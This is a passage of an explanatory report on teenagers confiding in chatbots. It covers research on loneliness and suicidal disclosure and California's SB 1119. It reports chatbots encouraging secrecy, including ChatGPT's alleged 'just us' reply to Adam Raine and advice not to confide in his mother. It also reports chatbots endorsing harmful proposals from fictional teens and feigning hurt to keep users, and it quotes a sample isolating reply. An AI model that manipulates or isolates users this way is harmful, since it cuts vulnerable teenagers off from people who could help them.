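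The friend who listens can suffer too. Malamut and Andrews cite earlier evidence that a teenager's co-rumination can increase their best friend's symptoms as well as their own. *Perceived Support from Best Friends and Depressive Symptoms During Adolescence* reports that when a pair of best friends had relatively many depressive symptoms, support between them was associated with a further relative increase in those symptoms. Two unhappy teenagers may therefore make each other worse even while supporting each other.

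### Whether a chatbot co-ruminates

When a girl keeps analysing a boy's one-word reply with a friend, the friend may be bored by the third evening. She may want to talk about her own week, or her mother may tell her to get off the phone. An agreeable chatbot could encourage the same kind of conversation without these limits. It will analyse the message for as long as the girl likes, and if it has stored their earlier conversations, it can bring in every previous message from the boy that she has shared.

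A few teenagers seem to use chatbots like this. In Brain & Life, Audrey Wang, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, says she has heard of people her age who can't fall asleep without a whole conversation with ChatGPT. This is probably unusual. According to AJMC's *AI Chatbot Use for Mental Health Advice Rises Sharply Among US Youth* (2026), 5.8% of the young people in the RAND survey who sought mental health advice from chatbots did so daily or nearly daily. That is about one in a hundred of all 12- to 21-year-olds.

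In other respects a chatbot should be safer than a friend. It can't become depressed, however much she tells it, so it won't add its own misery to hers. It may also turn sooner to what she could do, as ChatGPT did for the boy who was nervous about his soccer match. UMass Chan Medical School mentions Woebot, a chatbot built around cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to question unhelpful thoughts. Students who used it had fewer depressive symptoms after two weeks. Woebot isn't a general-purpose chatbot, but this is some evidence that a program can respond to unhappiness without prolonging it.

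A girl who co-ruminates with a chatbot may feel worse, and she doesn't gain a closer friend from it. Two friends who spend four evenings discussing a boy's message may also feel worse, but they usually grow closer, and one of them may later be there for the other when something more serious happens.

This is an inference, but researchers could test it fairly easily. They could adapt Rose's questionnaire and have teenagers answer it once about their closest friend and once about the chatbot they use most. They could then track the teenagers' symptoms and friendships for a year. They would also need to read some of the conversations, because teenagers may not notice that they have asked the same question many times.

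### When a teenager is in danger

Most secrets require nothing from the person who hears them, but if a girl says she has thought about killing herself, the listener may need to get help.

Many teenagers with suicidal thoughts tell someone. *Characteristics of Disclosure of Suicidal and Nonsuicidal Behaviors in a Clinical Sample* reviews earlier studies in which 39% to 78% had done so, with higher rates in the United States than elsewhere. Of those who had told anyone about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, 69% to 80% had told a friend or another young person. Only 27% had told a parent and 10% a mental health professional. The figures don't show whom they told first.

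*Exploring Adolescent Experiences with Disclosing Self-Injurious Thoughts and Behaviors Across Settings* (Fox, Bettis and colleagues, 2021) surveyed more than 1,000 Americans aged 13 to 17 who had received mental health treatment and had either harmed themselves or had suicidal thoughts. They too had told friends about this most often.

Adults, by contrast, seem more likely to tell family than friends about suicidal thoughts, according to research summarised by Fox and colleagues. *Disclosure of suicidal ideation and behaviours*, by Hallford, Rusanov and colleagues, combined 94 studies covering more than a million people. *Predictors and patterns of suicidal ideation disclosures among American adults* reports that Hallford and colleagues' estimates were also higher for family than for friends, although they could not compare the two directly.

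A chatbot that replaces a 15-year-old's friends removes the people she is most likely to tell about suicidal thoughts, whereas a 40-year-old who loses friends this way may still have a husband or sister to tell. This is one of the better reasons to think that isolating behaviour is riskier for teenagers.

### Those who tell nobody

In *Characterizing Silence*, Spears, Shin and Cha (2025) surveyed 154 American teenagers who had had suicidal thoughts and found that 28% had told no relative, friend or partner about them. That share is slightly too high because the researchers left out 30 others who had told everyone in their lives. Including them lowers it to about 23%, close to the 22% that Fox and colleagues found. Both teams recruited through Instagram, and few boys took part.

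The teenagers in Spears and colleagues' study each chose one person they often confided in but had not told about their suicidal thoughts, then rated possible reasons for not telling that person on a scale from 0 to 4. The strongest reason was wanting to deal with it themselves (2.64), followed by fear of a bad reaction (2.41). Not wanting anyone to intervene (1.49) and expecting the person to dismiss the problem (1.00) were rated lower.

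All of these are also reasons to tell a chatbot. A girl can feel that she is still handling things herself, and she won't have to see anyone shocked or in tears. A chatbot could reach some teenagers who would otherwise tell nobody, and if it persuaded even a few of them to tell a person, that would be a real benefit.

The teenagers who had told nobody about their suicidal thoughts were closer to the person they chose than those who had told someone. Those who had told someone may well have told the person closest to them, and so answered about someone less close. Still, the result suggests that teenagers can keep suicidal thoughts secret even when they have a close confidant.

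### What a friend can do

A friend who learns that a girl is having suicidal thoughts can break the secret by telling her own mother or a teacher, or she can refuse to leave until the girl rings someone. She may also notice, without being told, that the girl has stopped eating lunch or is giving her things away.

Many friends probably don't do this. A 14-year-old may have promised to keep quiet, or may not realize how serious the situation is. Researchers know little about what usually happens next. *Young people's disclosure of suicidal thoughts and behavior*, a review of the research, found that few studies had recorded how a disclosure affected the young person who made it or the person who heard it.

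Some prevention programmes try to make friends more likely to act. Sources of Strength, an American school programme, trains influential pupils to encourage friends to turn to trusted adults, and to involve an adult themselves if a friend is suicidal. Wyman, Brown and colleagues (2010) tested it in 18 high schools, some of which started at once while others waited. After four months, trained pupils in the larger schools were about four times as likely as untrained ones to have referred a suicidal friend to an adult. The trial did not show whether fewer pupils attempted suicide.

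The programme treats a friend's secret as something an adult may need to know, which is the opposite of ChatGPT's "just us" reply to Adam Raine.

### How chatbots respond in a crisis

A chatbot can recommend a crisis line, ask whether a teenager is safe and urge her to wake her parents. If she ignores the advice, a friend can tell a teacher the next morning, but a chatbot can't alert anyone unless the company has built a way for it to do so.

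Chatbots have also sometimes given bad advice. In *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents* (2025), the psychiatrist Andrew Clark presented each of ten therapy and companion chatbots with six harmful or unwise proposals from fictional teenagers. The chatbots endorsed the proposal in 19 of the 60 cases, and none of the ten opposed all six.

UMass Chan Medical School reports that both therapeutic and general-purpose chatbots responded inadequately to suicidal thoughts. Even when they gave a crisis line number, they often continued the conversation as before. In November 2025, Common Sense Media rated general-purpose chatbots unacceptably risky for supporting teenagers' mental health.

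Whether a chatbot should stop the conversation is debatable. A friend who gave the girl a phone number and then refused to speak would seem cruel, and the girl might be less willing to tell the next person. A chatbot could keep talking while returning to the questions of who is nearby and whether she will tell them. The greater danger is that it gives the number once and then goes back to discussing her despair.

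Long conversations seem to be riskier. Clinicians warn in the UMass Chan Medical School article that chatbots' safeguards tend to weaken as a conversation goes on, so a girl who starts at two in the morning may get worse answers at three. OpenAI said much the same about its own safeguards after the Raines sued. A human friend may also give worse answers as she gets tired, but she is likely to become more worried if the girl keeps talking about dying.

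These findings may already be out of date. Companies have replaced many of the models people used in 2025, and a newer one could respond much better. Teenagers often bring up suicide gradually, so testing a single reply would not show whether it does. A better test would have a simulated teenager start with homework, mention a quarrel, confide over several weeks and only then hint at suicidal thoughts. Researchers would check whether the chatbot detected the hint, whether it suggested telling a particular person and whether it was still doing so a hundred messages later.

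Tests of a chatbot should compare its replies with those of ordinary teenagers, since it would most often replace a friend. A frightened 15-year-old may respond to a friend's confidence with a joke or an hour of silence, and many chatbots would probably do better in the first few minutes. But the next day at school, the 15-year-old can still ask her friend how she is and go with her to find a teacher.

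## What studies of teenagers who confide in chatbots have found

Research on secrecy, independence and friendship gives reason to expect that a chatbot could isolate a teenager. Researchers need to study chatbot users to learn whether this happens, whether chatbots affect teenagers more than adults, which teenagers they affect most, and whether they replace human company or make up for a lack of it. Few studies so far involve teenagers, so much of the evidence comes from adults.

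### Why teenagers might respond more strongly

Psychologists have long regarded teenagers as unusually sensitive to what others think of them. *I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025) cites a 2013 review by Leah Somerville on this point and adds that young adolescents are also sensitive to trouble with family and friends. A girl who fears that her classmates will laugh at her has a reason to confide in a chatbot instead.

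In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas (2026) argues that adolescents may be especially vulnerable because their social sensitivity is more developed than their impulse control. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review of recent research by Nagata, Hur and colleagues (2026), makes a similar argument about brain development. Both arguments are predictions from what psychologists know about adolescence, not findings from comparing teenagers and adults who use chatbots.

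A second line of research concerns anthropomorphism, the tendency to see human qualities in things that aren't human. The psychologist Nicholas Epley and others proposed in 2007 that people do this more when they want company. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers told some people that they were likely to end up alone, and those people then attributed more of a mind to machines.

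If the theory is right, a lonely 13-year-old will find it easier than a contented one to believe that a chatbot cares about her. But the same should be true of a lonely 50-year-old man, so the theory is better at predicting which people are susceptible than how old they are.

### A warm chatbot and a plain one

In the most relevant experiment on teenagers, Kim and colleagues recruited 284 American pairs of a parent and a child aged 11 to 15. Everyone read two short conversations, in random order, between a chatbot and a student whose classmates had ignored their ideas for a group project.

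In one conversation the chatbot used a relational style. It was warm, spoke in the first person and promised to be there for the student, saying, "I care, and I'm always here to listen to you, anytime." In the other it used a transparent style, which was also supportive but made clear that the words came from a machine without feelings. The children rated each chatbot from 1 to 5.

| Children's average rating | Relational style | Transparent style |
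|---|---|---|
| Likeable | 4.38 | 3.77 |
| Human-like | 4.03 | 3.30 |
| Trustworthy | 3.95 | 3.64 |
| Emotionally close | 3.62 | 2.83 |
| Helpful | 4.29 | 3.88 |

The gap between the two chatbots was widest in emotional closeness. The children may well have found the warm chatbot more helpful too. Kim and colleagues conclude that the children found the two similarly helpful, because the difference in helpfulness was not statistically significant. That conclusion is shaky, since the difference was larger than the one in trust, which was significant.

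When asked which chatbot they preferred, 66.8% of the children chose the relational one, 13.8% chose the transparent one, and the rest liked both equally. Among parents, 53.4% chose the relational one and 28.8% the transparent one. These percentages leave out people who were unsure or wanted neither. If the 27 children who wanted neither chatbot and the four who were unsure are included, the share of children who preferred the relational one falls to about 60%.

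Children who preferred the relational style had poorer family relationships than those who preferred the transparent style, according to their parents. Their family relationship scores averaged 46.6, compared with 51.9 for the other group, on a scale where 50 is typical and the standard deviation is 10. They also reported more stress and anxiety than that group, though there was no clear difference in depressive symptoms. They got on less well with other young people than the children who liked both chatbots did.

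Kim and colleagues describe the relational style as especially appealing to vulnerable adolescents, but the children who chose it were close to average on most of these measures, as expected of a group that included most of the sample. Their average anxiety score was 51.3. The unusual group was the one that preferred the transparent style, only about 35 children with an average score of 44.9. It might be more accurate to say that most children like a warm chatbot and a few unusually calm ones don't need the warmth.

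The experiment has other limits. The children only read conversations, and liking a page of text is very different from confiding in a program every night for months. They were also unusually familiar with such programs, since 58% had used a companion app. The student's lines differed slightly between the two versions ("Today was awful" became "Today wasn't good"), which might have affected how the children felt about the chatbot's replies.

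Both chatbots gave good advice, which is the experiment's most important limit for the argument about isolation. The relational one encouraged the student to tell the group how they felt, and by the end the student was thinking of doing so. The experiment therefore tested warmth rather than isolating behaviour, although the promise to be there "anytime" comes close to the kind of exclusive bond that worries psychologists. It shows that young teenagers feel closer to a chatbot that talks this way, but not whether they would give up on their classmates if it told them to.

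### Comparing teenagers with adults

The parents in this experiment were less keen on the relational style than their children were, but the two groups may not be comparable because the paper is inconsistent about what the parents were choosing. It describes them in one place as picking a chatbot for their child and in another as picking one for their own lives. If they were choosing for their child, the gap of 13 percentage points may only show that parents are cautious on their children's behalf, since a father might enjoy a warm chatbot himself and still want his 12-year-old to have the other one.

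The parents in Kim and colleagues' study also rated both chatbots on closeness, trust and other measures, but the published analysis uses only the children's ratings. The researchers could still compare the two groups. If the parents felt just as close to the relational chatbot as the children did, it would be hard to argue that its way of talking affects teenagers especially strongly.

Age differences within each study are only weak evidence, and they do not show a steady decline in susceptibility from childhood onwards. Younger children in the experiment trusted the relational chatbot slightly more than older ones did (a correlation of −0.15 between age and trust), but they did not find it more human-like. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed adult Character.AI users twice for *Living with AI Companions* and found that older users went on to use chatbots slightly more intensively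 than younger ones who had started at the same level.

None of these studies gave teenagers and adults the same chatbot to confide in and compared the results, so the claim that teenagers are more susceptible rests on indirect reasons, such as their parents' power over them and their tendency to confide suicidal thoughts to friends. Those are good reasons, but they concern teenagers' circumstances as much as their psychology. A 30-year-old who lived under her parents' rules and had only a few close friends might be just as susceptible.

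### What teenagers write about companion chatbots

In *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives*, Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues (2026) analysed 318 Reddit posts about Character.AI by users whose posts indicated they were 13 to 17. They searched for posts containing words such as "addict", "obsess" and "unhealthy", so teenagers who used the app happily for an hour a week were unlikely to be included.

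Most of the posts that gave a reason for starting to use a chatbot described trouble. Coping with stress or distress came up in 39 posts, loneliness in 24, and wanting mental health support in 13. Ten mentioned creative writing and eight boredom. As examples of compensation, one teenager made a character to act as a kind father, and another started after a girlfriend left.

Other posts describe chatbots displacing friends and hobbies. Twenty-four mention neglected friendships or growing isolation, and the same number give loneliness as a reason for starting to use chatbots. One writer regretted having stopped answering the friend who introduced them to Character.AI. Another had given up drawing and reading. Some teenagers cut down when their offline lives improved, which suggests that offline life can also displace chatbot use.

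The second study, *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026), covers much more material. The researchers started with nearly 900,000 posts from 260 Reddit communities and narrowed them to 3,930 that a language model classified as written by teenagers. In a check on 1,000 posts, about 95% of the posts the model classified this way were classified correctly, but it missed about a quarter of the posts by teenagers.

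Many of these users described benefits. One tried out different pronouns with a chatbot, found it less awkward than trying them with a person, and realised something about their gender. Another practised romantic conversations and then felt confident enough to tell a crush how they felt. Some found it easier to describe panic or a painful memory through a fictional scene than directly. Others valued getting help without waiting for permission or an appointment.

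Some of the same features caused trouble. One user felt that the chatbot gave them so much that real people could hardly meet their expectations. Another felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because doing so seemed to hurt the chatbot, which they knew wasn't real. A third said a character acted upset whenever they told it they would be away for a while.

De Freitas suggests that this kind of guilt arises because people have an urge to look after anyone who seems distressed, and a chatbot that acts hurt triggers it. Leaving then means giving up a source of comfort and abandoning someone who appears to need help. If this is right, a teenager might neglect her friends out of a sense of duty to the chatbot as well as a preference for its company. De Freitas proposes ways to test the idea, but for now the teenager's guilt is only anecdotal evidence for it.

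Harms such as guilt, lost time and trouble at school appeared in 1,730 posts, and the comfort of having a chatbot always available appeared in 1,553, with some posts counted under both. The search favoured posts that combined attachment with distress, so harms were bound to feature heavily, and the posts can't show how common any of this is.

Neither study's main themes include chatbots telling teenagers to keep things from other people. This is only weak evidence that such advice is unusual, because the researchers were looking for signs of dependence, and a teenager who thought the advice was sensible would have had no reason to complain about it on Reddit.

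### Why lonely users prove little

Several surveys have found that troubled or isolated people rely on chatbots more. Kim and colleagues cite a Danish study in which high school students who had supportive conversations with chatbots were lonelier than those who didn't use them. *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence* found that adolescents who reported more emotional abuse were more dependent on AI. In *The adaptive ecological trap*, an interview study, a ninth-grade girl said her parents might lecture her if she told them some of her secrets and worries.

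It is tempting to conclude that chatbots make teenagers lonely, but the people who choose to use something often differ from those who don't. Researchers call this selection. Suppose that 200 out of 1,000 teenagers are lonely. Half of the lonely ones confide in a chatbot, but only one in eight of the others do, and the chatbot has no effect on anyone's loneliness. A survey would find this:

| | Confide in a chatbot | Don't confide in a chatbot |
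|---|---|---|
| Lonely | 100 | 100 |
| Not lonely | 100 | 700 |
| Share who are lonely | 50% | 12.5% |

Teenagers who confide in a chatbot are four times as likely to be lonely as those who don't, although the chatbot had no effect on their loneliness. Even if it had helped 20 of the lonely users stop being lonely, 40% of users would still be lonely, more than three times the share among the other teenagers.

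Displacement could produce the same table. Suppose instead that lonely teenagers are no more likely than others to confide in a chatbot, and 125 of the 1,000 are lonely at the start, including 25 of the 200 users. If the chatbot then makes another 75 users lonely, 50% of users and 12.5% of the others will again be lonely when surveyed. A single survey can't distinguish this from a case in which the chatbot made no one lonely.

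Survey results also conflict on whether chatbots help lonely people. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes research finding that people with few social contacts who sought emotional support from AI companions had lower well-being. But *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large study of Japanese adults in which companion users had higher well-being, with the strongest association among the loneliest people. Either result could be due to differences between people who choose to use companions and those who don't. For instance, the lonely people in the Japanese study who used companions might have been those who still had the energy to try something new.

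### Following the same people over time

Researchers who survey the same people twice can see whether loneliness or chatbot use came first. Nagata and colleagues call such evidence on adolescents "especially limited" and describe a single study on anxiety and depression.

For *AI Technology panic* (2024), Huang, Lai and colleagues surveyed 3,843 Chinese adolescents, aged 13 on average, in the spring and autumn of 2022. Those who were more anxious or depressed in the spring were more dependent on AI by the autumn, but dependence in the spring did not predict more anxiety or depression later. Wanting to escape from problems and wanting social contact explained part of the link, whereas wanting entertainment or practical help did not. These results suggest that distressed adolescents were using AI to compensate for problems and unmet social needs.

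We can learn little about today's chatbots from the study. ChatGPT came out only at the end of November 2022, and Huang and colleagues asked about AI of every kind, including voice assistants such as Siri, which few people confide in. The study also covered only about half a year, and it measured dependence, which is different from confiding. A teenager could rely heavily on AI for homework without telling it anything personal.

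A study of somewhat older students suggests that chatbots might both help and harm the same person. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* surveyed students three times. Those who felt more supported by chatbots were less lonely at the next survey, by about 0.9 points on an eight-question scale for each standard deviation of extra support. But they also became slightly more anxious about dealing with people, and the more anxious students later became lonelier. The effects were small, and the researchers warn against treating them as proof of causation.

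In adults, the findings can depend on how researchers measure loneliness. The 12-month study that Hedrih described as suggesting a loop, *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 people and measured loneliness in two ways. On a single question about emotional isolation, people who used chatbots more for company later became lonelier. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not predict feeling less connected. The evidence for harm and the evidence for compensation came from different measures, and the researchers call the analysis exploratory.

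Zhang and colleagues come closest to testing displacement directly. They surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. All were adults, averaging about 30 years old at the start. At the second survey, people who used the chatbots more intensively, treated them more as companions or confided more in them also spent less time with others in person. Those who spent less time with others had lower well-being.

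The researchers interpret this as displacement, but they measured time with other people only at the second survey, so they can't tell which change came first. A man whose girlfriend has moved out, for example, will probably see fewer people, talk to Character.AI more and feel worse, all because of the break-up. How people used the chatbots at the first survey had no significant direct link with their well-being a year later. The suggested indirect link, through less time with other people, was also weak. One standard deviation more intensive use went with well-being about a fiftieth of a standard deviation lower.

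Participants who had been happier or had used the chatbots more intensively at the start were less likely to complete the second survey. The researchers adjusted for this, but they can't know how the 743 people who dropped out were doing.

### Randomised trials

Guingrich and Graziano avoided selection bias by randomly assigning 183 American adults to either talk to Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. Replika had no significant overall effect on people's social health or relationships. Those who saw it as more human-like reported a bigger effect on their interactions with family and friends, but the measure didn't distinguish helpful effects from harmful ones. We therefore can't tell from this result whether a teenager who thinks of her chatbot as a person is in more danger or benefits more.

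This null result doesn't rule out a small effect. With about 90 people in each group, a trial can reliably detect only a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations, although surveying people repeatedly helps somewhat. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* had more than three times as many participants and found that giving up AI for two weeks reduced loneliness by only 0.1 standard deviations. Guingrich and Graziano could easily have missed an effect of that size.

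The larger trials of using or giving up AI, including the French one by Fréget and colleagues, suggest that AI use displaces some social contact. In the deactivation trial, daily reports showed that the gap in social contact between people who gave up AI and those who didn't widened over the fortnight. Those who gave it up seem to have spent a little of the time they got back with other people.

Another trial, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), tested whether an AI's warmth matters over time. The researchers adjusted a model internally so that it either sought a relationship with the user or avoided one. People felt better right after talking to the relationship-seeking version, but this benefit shrank over repeated conversations while their attachment to the AI persisted. After a month, there was no detectable difference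 in emotional or social health between users of the two versions, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out a difference much larger than a tenth of a standard deviation.

This trial is the best available evidence on whether the kind of warmth that appealed to the children in Kim and colleagues' experiment does lasting harm, and its results are fairly reassuring. However, everyone in the trial talked to an AI, so it could not detect harm that both versions caused. A month may also be too short, because harm may appear later if someone stays attached to a chatbot after it has stopped cheering them up.

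Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, report on what appears to be the same trial with OpenAI that Shi and colleagues used. Participants talked to ChatGPT about personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. Those assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who could choose, but also less emotionally dependent on ChatGPT. Having to discuss feelings every day may be unpleasant with any listener, so the chatbot itself may not explain the difference in loneliness.

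In this trial, people who used ChatGPT longest each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, which is the finding most relevant to a teenager who talks to it all night. But participants chose how long to talk, and someone with an empty evening has more time to chat, so this finding is open to selection bias even though the trial was randomised. The average participant talked for about five minutes a day, and even the heaviest user averaged only 28 minutes, far less than in Adam Raine's case.

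Some trials have found benefits. De Freitas describes a six-week study in which university students who used a wellness-oriented AI companion were less lonely and felt more connected to their university than students without it. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the companion displaced human contact, and it suggests that a companion designed to support well-being can do so without replacing people. De Freitas also points out a weakness in Li and colleagues' comparison of a chatbot with a fellow student. The paired students had first met briefly in person, which may have helped.

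The trials suggest that ordinary chatbot use replaces a little of adults' socializing with other people, while the only long-running study of younger teenagers suggests that unhappiness comes before reliance on AI. These results are compatible. A boy might turn to a chatbot because he has nobody to talk to at lunch, then miss a chance to make a friend because he is looking at his phone.

### From adults to teenagers

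The adult trials could understate the effect on teenagers. A researcher argues in ASU News' *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows* (2026) that teenagers are still learning how to conduct relationships. A loneliness questionnaire after four weeks wouldn't detect whether they had missed practice at this, and no study has yet followed teenagers long enough to look for it.

The adult trials could also overstate the effect on teenagers. An adult who works from home and talks to a chatbot in the evening could go days without seeing anyone, while teenagers have to spend most weekdays at school with people their own age. School may therefore limit how much human company a chatbot can displace, at least during term time.

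The biggest gap is that none of these trials set out to test chatbots that try to isolate their users. They mostly measured the effects of talking to ordinary or friendly chatbots, which were usually small. A chatbot that tells a teenager her brother doesn't really know her might have a much larger effect, or she might dismiss it. Researchers could not ethically assign teenagers to a chatbot that discourages them from confiding in people. But they could assign some to a chatbot that encourages them to confide in people and others to an ordinary one, then count how many in each group had done so.

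## Changing how chatbots talk to teenagers

A company can change how its chatbot replies without any action by teenagers or parents, so the change also reaches teenagers whose parents don't know they confide in it. But the kind of reply that draws one teenager away from her friends may be the only comfort another gets that night, so a clumsy change could hurt some of the teenagers it is meant to protect.

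### Current rules and policies

California passed its first law on companion chatbots, SB 243, in October 2025. According to LegiScan's *Bill Text*, a company that knows a user is a minor must tell them they are talking to AI. During a continuing conversation, it must also remind them at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human.

A second California law, SB 1119, goes much further. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the law is named after Adam Raine and that OpenAI supported it. Its rules on conversation take effect on 1 July 2027, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026).

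| | SB 243 | SB 1119, from July 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder that the chatbot isn't human | Every three hours | Periodically in long conversations, in language suited to a child |
| Time | A suggested break every three hours | One hour per session and two hours a day, unless a parent changes this |
| Memory of earlier conversations | No rule | Off, unless a parent changes this |
| Claiming a special understanding of the child | No rule | Company must take reasonable measures to prevent it |
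| Encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support | No rule | Company must take reasonable measures to prevent it |
| Discouraging the child from telling a suitable adult about health or safety concerns | No rule | Company must take reasonable measures to prevent it |

SB 1119 also deletes SB 243's special rules for minors. Californian laws usually take effect on 1 January of the following year, and if the deletion does too, children there could spend six months with neither law's protections for minors. Both laws apply to companion chatbots, so their reach depends partly on how courts interpret that term. The suit over Google's AI Mode may be an early test of that question.

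OpenAI has voluntarily adopted some similar rules. In *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), it promised to put teenagers' safety first, encourage offline relationships, avoid condescending to teenagers or treating them as adults, and be open about what to expect. ChatGPT should also take extra care when a teenager asks it to keep a secret about unsafe behaviour.

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a version of ChatGPT for 13- to 17-year-olds that launched in August. This version should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings.

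These policies describe what OpenAI wants ChatGPT to do, and there is little public evidence of how often it does. The company has started publishing tests of how its models treat under-18s. The areas it lists are self-harm, eating disorders, violence, age-restricted goods and sexual content, but not emotional reliance. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, but that figure covered users of all ages. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the teenage version creates less dependence than the adult one.

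In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed rules on human-like AI. The draft called for a reminder to pause after two hours of continuous use, and for a guardian's consent before a minor used AI for emotional companionship.

### A less relational style

A warm chatbot that promises to be there at any hour can make tired or distracted people look worse by comparison. A plainer style might weaken that effect. Kim and colleagues found in their experiment that children felt closer to the relational chatbot than to the transparent one. They also cite a study in which a week of talking to a relational chatbot produced stronger bonds than a week with a less relational one.

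Weaker bonds may not mean less harm, though. In the month-long trial that compared a relationship-seeking AI with a relationship-avoiding one, users of both had similar emotional and social health by the end.

The transparent chatbot in the experiment could also be rather dull. When the student asked why nobody had listened, it replied in part, "Research shows clearly sharing feelings can help improve teamwork." A 12-year-old who has had a bad day might reasonably close the window. If she then opens a companion app that calls her its best friend, the plain style has made things worse. This is a reason to apply such rules to every company at once, which a law could do.

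Companies could let chatbots express sympathy to teenagers without claiming to have feelings or making promises. The relational chatbot in Kim and colleagues' experiment did all three: it expressed sympathy ("That sounds really frustrating"), claimed to have feelings ("I care") and made promises ("I've got your back no matter what happens"). Because the researchers varied these together, the experiment can't show which one made children feel close to the chatbot. OpenAI's rules for teenagers seem to allow a sympathetic chatbot of this kind, since they don't forbid kindness, only implying that ChatGPT has feelings.

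A chatbot that doesn't sound warm or human can still isolate a teenager. If it tells a girl "Your mother is unlikely to respond constructively", it may persuade her not to confide in her mother. It can also agree with everything she says. One teenager interviewed by Hopelab asked why anyone used to constant agreement would "go talk to somebody who might disagree with you". It makes sense that SB 1119 covers excessive flattery separately, because changing a chatbot's tone won't necessarily make it disagree more.

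### Reminders that a chatbot isn't human

Lawmakers hope that people who are regularly told a chatbot isn't human will depend on it less. New York's law requires companion chatbots to tell users of all ages, at least every three hours, that they aren't talking to a human and that the AI can't feel human emotion.

Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study health and technology at two American universities, doubt that reminding users they are talking to a chatbot works. In an interview with Higley (2026), *Ask the expert*, Campos-Castillo says several studies have found that people who feel attached to chatbots already know what they are talking to, so the reminder gives them no new information.

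Reminding teenagers that a chatbot isn't human might even increase their attachment to it. One young woman told Hopelab that she felt "completely comfortable" telling AI anything, since it isn't a person who could use her business against her. The reminder would repeat her reason for confiding, and confiding tends to strengthen attachment.

The researchers also worry that the reminders could cause distress. A boy who believes he has nobody else may find it painful to hear every three hours that his one companion can't feel anything. Campos-Castillo warns that he might even want to join the chatbot in its reality, and UWM's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say* quotes her as saying that a young person who died by suicide expressed such a wish in a final message. The researchers think reminders do more harm when someone is lonely than when the subject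 is less emotional.

Their argument comes from a commentary rather than a trial, and one message can't show that reminders cause suicidal thoughts. Still, it is a good reason to test a reminder before requiring it every three hours. Teenagers can also know that a chatbot is a program without keeping that in mind. The teenager on Reddit who felt guilty about hurting a chatbot knew it wasn't real, but it might have helped if the chatbot had said at the right moment, "You can't hurt me by going out with someone."

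That sentence addresses the teenager's actual mistake, which a notice on a timer would probably miss. SB 1119 requires periodic notices but lets companies choose the wording and frequency, so they could compare several versions. Companies should measure whether teenagers feel worse or turn to other people afterwards, as well as whether they can remember that the chatbot is AI.

### Claims to be the only confidant

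A rule against chatbots claiming to be the only one who understands a user would prohibit the clearest isolating behaviour. Companies can probably follow it in most short conversations. In tests by Kaffee and colleagues, chatbots rarely presented themselves as superior to people in a first reply, and some pointed the user towards other people without prompting. Following the rule is harder after a user has confided in a chatbot for months, because chatbots' replies change as users tell them more.

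Suppose a 14-year-old girl tells a chatbot that her friends have dropped her and that she spends most lunchtimes crying in the school toilets. She adds, "I can't tell anyone but you."

An isolating reply might be, "I'm so glad you have me. They've never seen you the way I do, and this can stay between us." It flatters her, criticizes her friends and treats her silence as a bond with the chatbot. It also accepts the word "can't" without asking what she means.

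A better reply would be, "That sounds like a miserable way to spend lunch. You don't have to decide tonight who to tell. I'm an AI, so I can't sit with you tomorrow. Is there one person who might take it well, even if you only told them part of it?" Here the chatbot responds to the crying first and doesn't press her to confess everything to her parents. It says only once that it is an AI, when that matters because she needs company at lunch. She could name a cousin, a teacher or a girl in her art class.

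Her answer may also show what she means by "can't". She might be embarrassed, she might have promised to keep quiet, or someone at home might be hurting her. In that last case, telling her to talk to her parents could put her in danger, so the chatbot should help her find someone else. If she had mentioned suicidal thoughts, it should ask at once whether she is safe and who is nearby, rather than suggest that she decide later.

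The better reply also avoids promising secrecy, because a chatbot can't honestly promise it. Higley notes that companion chatbots lack the legal confidentiality that protects conversations with a therapist. One young adult told Hopelab that a ChatGPT log was "just exclusive to you" and could simply be deleted. Under SB 1119, if a company knows that a child has seriously harmed themselves because of conversations with its chatbot, it will have to keep the relevant records for at least three years. A girl who later learns that "just between us" was untrue may trust her next confidant less, even if that confidant is a person.

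SB 1119 would cover much of what ChatGPT allegedly told Adam Raine. ChatGPT's comparison of itself with his brother looks like a claim to special understanding. The advice not to confide in his mother discouraged him from telling an adult about a danger to his health.

But the law mentions only "a qualified professional or appropriate adult", not friends, and only health or safety concerns. A chatbot that told the crying girl not to bother her one remaining friend might not break any rule, unless it also claimed a special bond or encouraged her to rely on it instead. Best friends are teenagers' most common confidants, so a better rule would cover discouraging a child from confiding in any trustworthy person.

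Any list of forbidden phrases will miss some isolating replies. "You don't owe your mother an explanation" doesn't mention the chatbot, and it may be good advice for a girl with a crush but terrible advice if an adult is sending her sexual messages. Companies therefore need to test whole conversations, including what the teenager is keeping secret, rather than search for phrases such as "only me".

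### Helping a teenager tell someone

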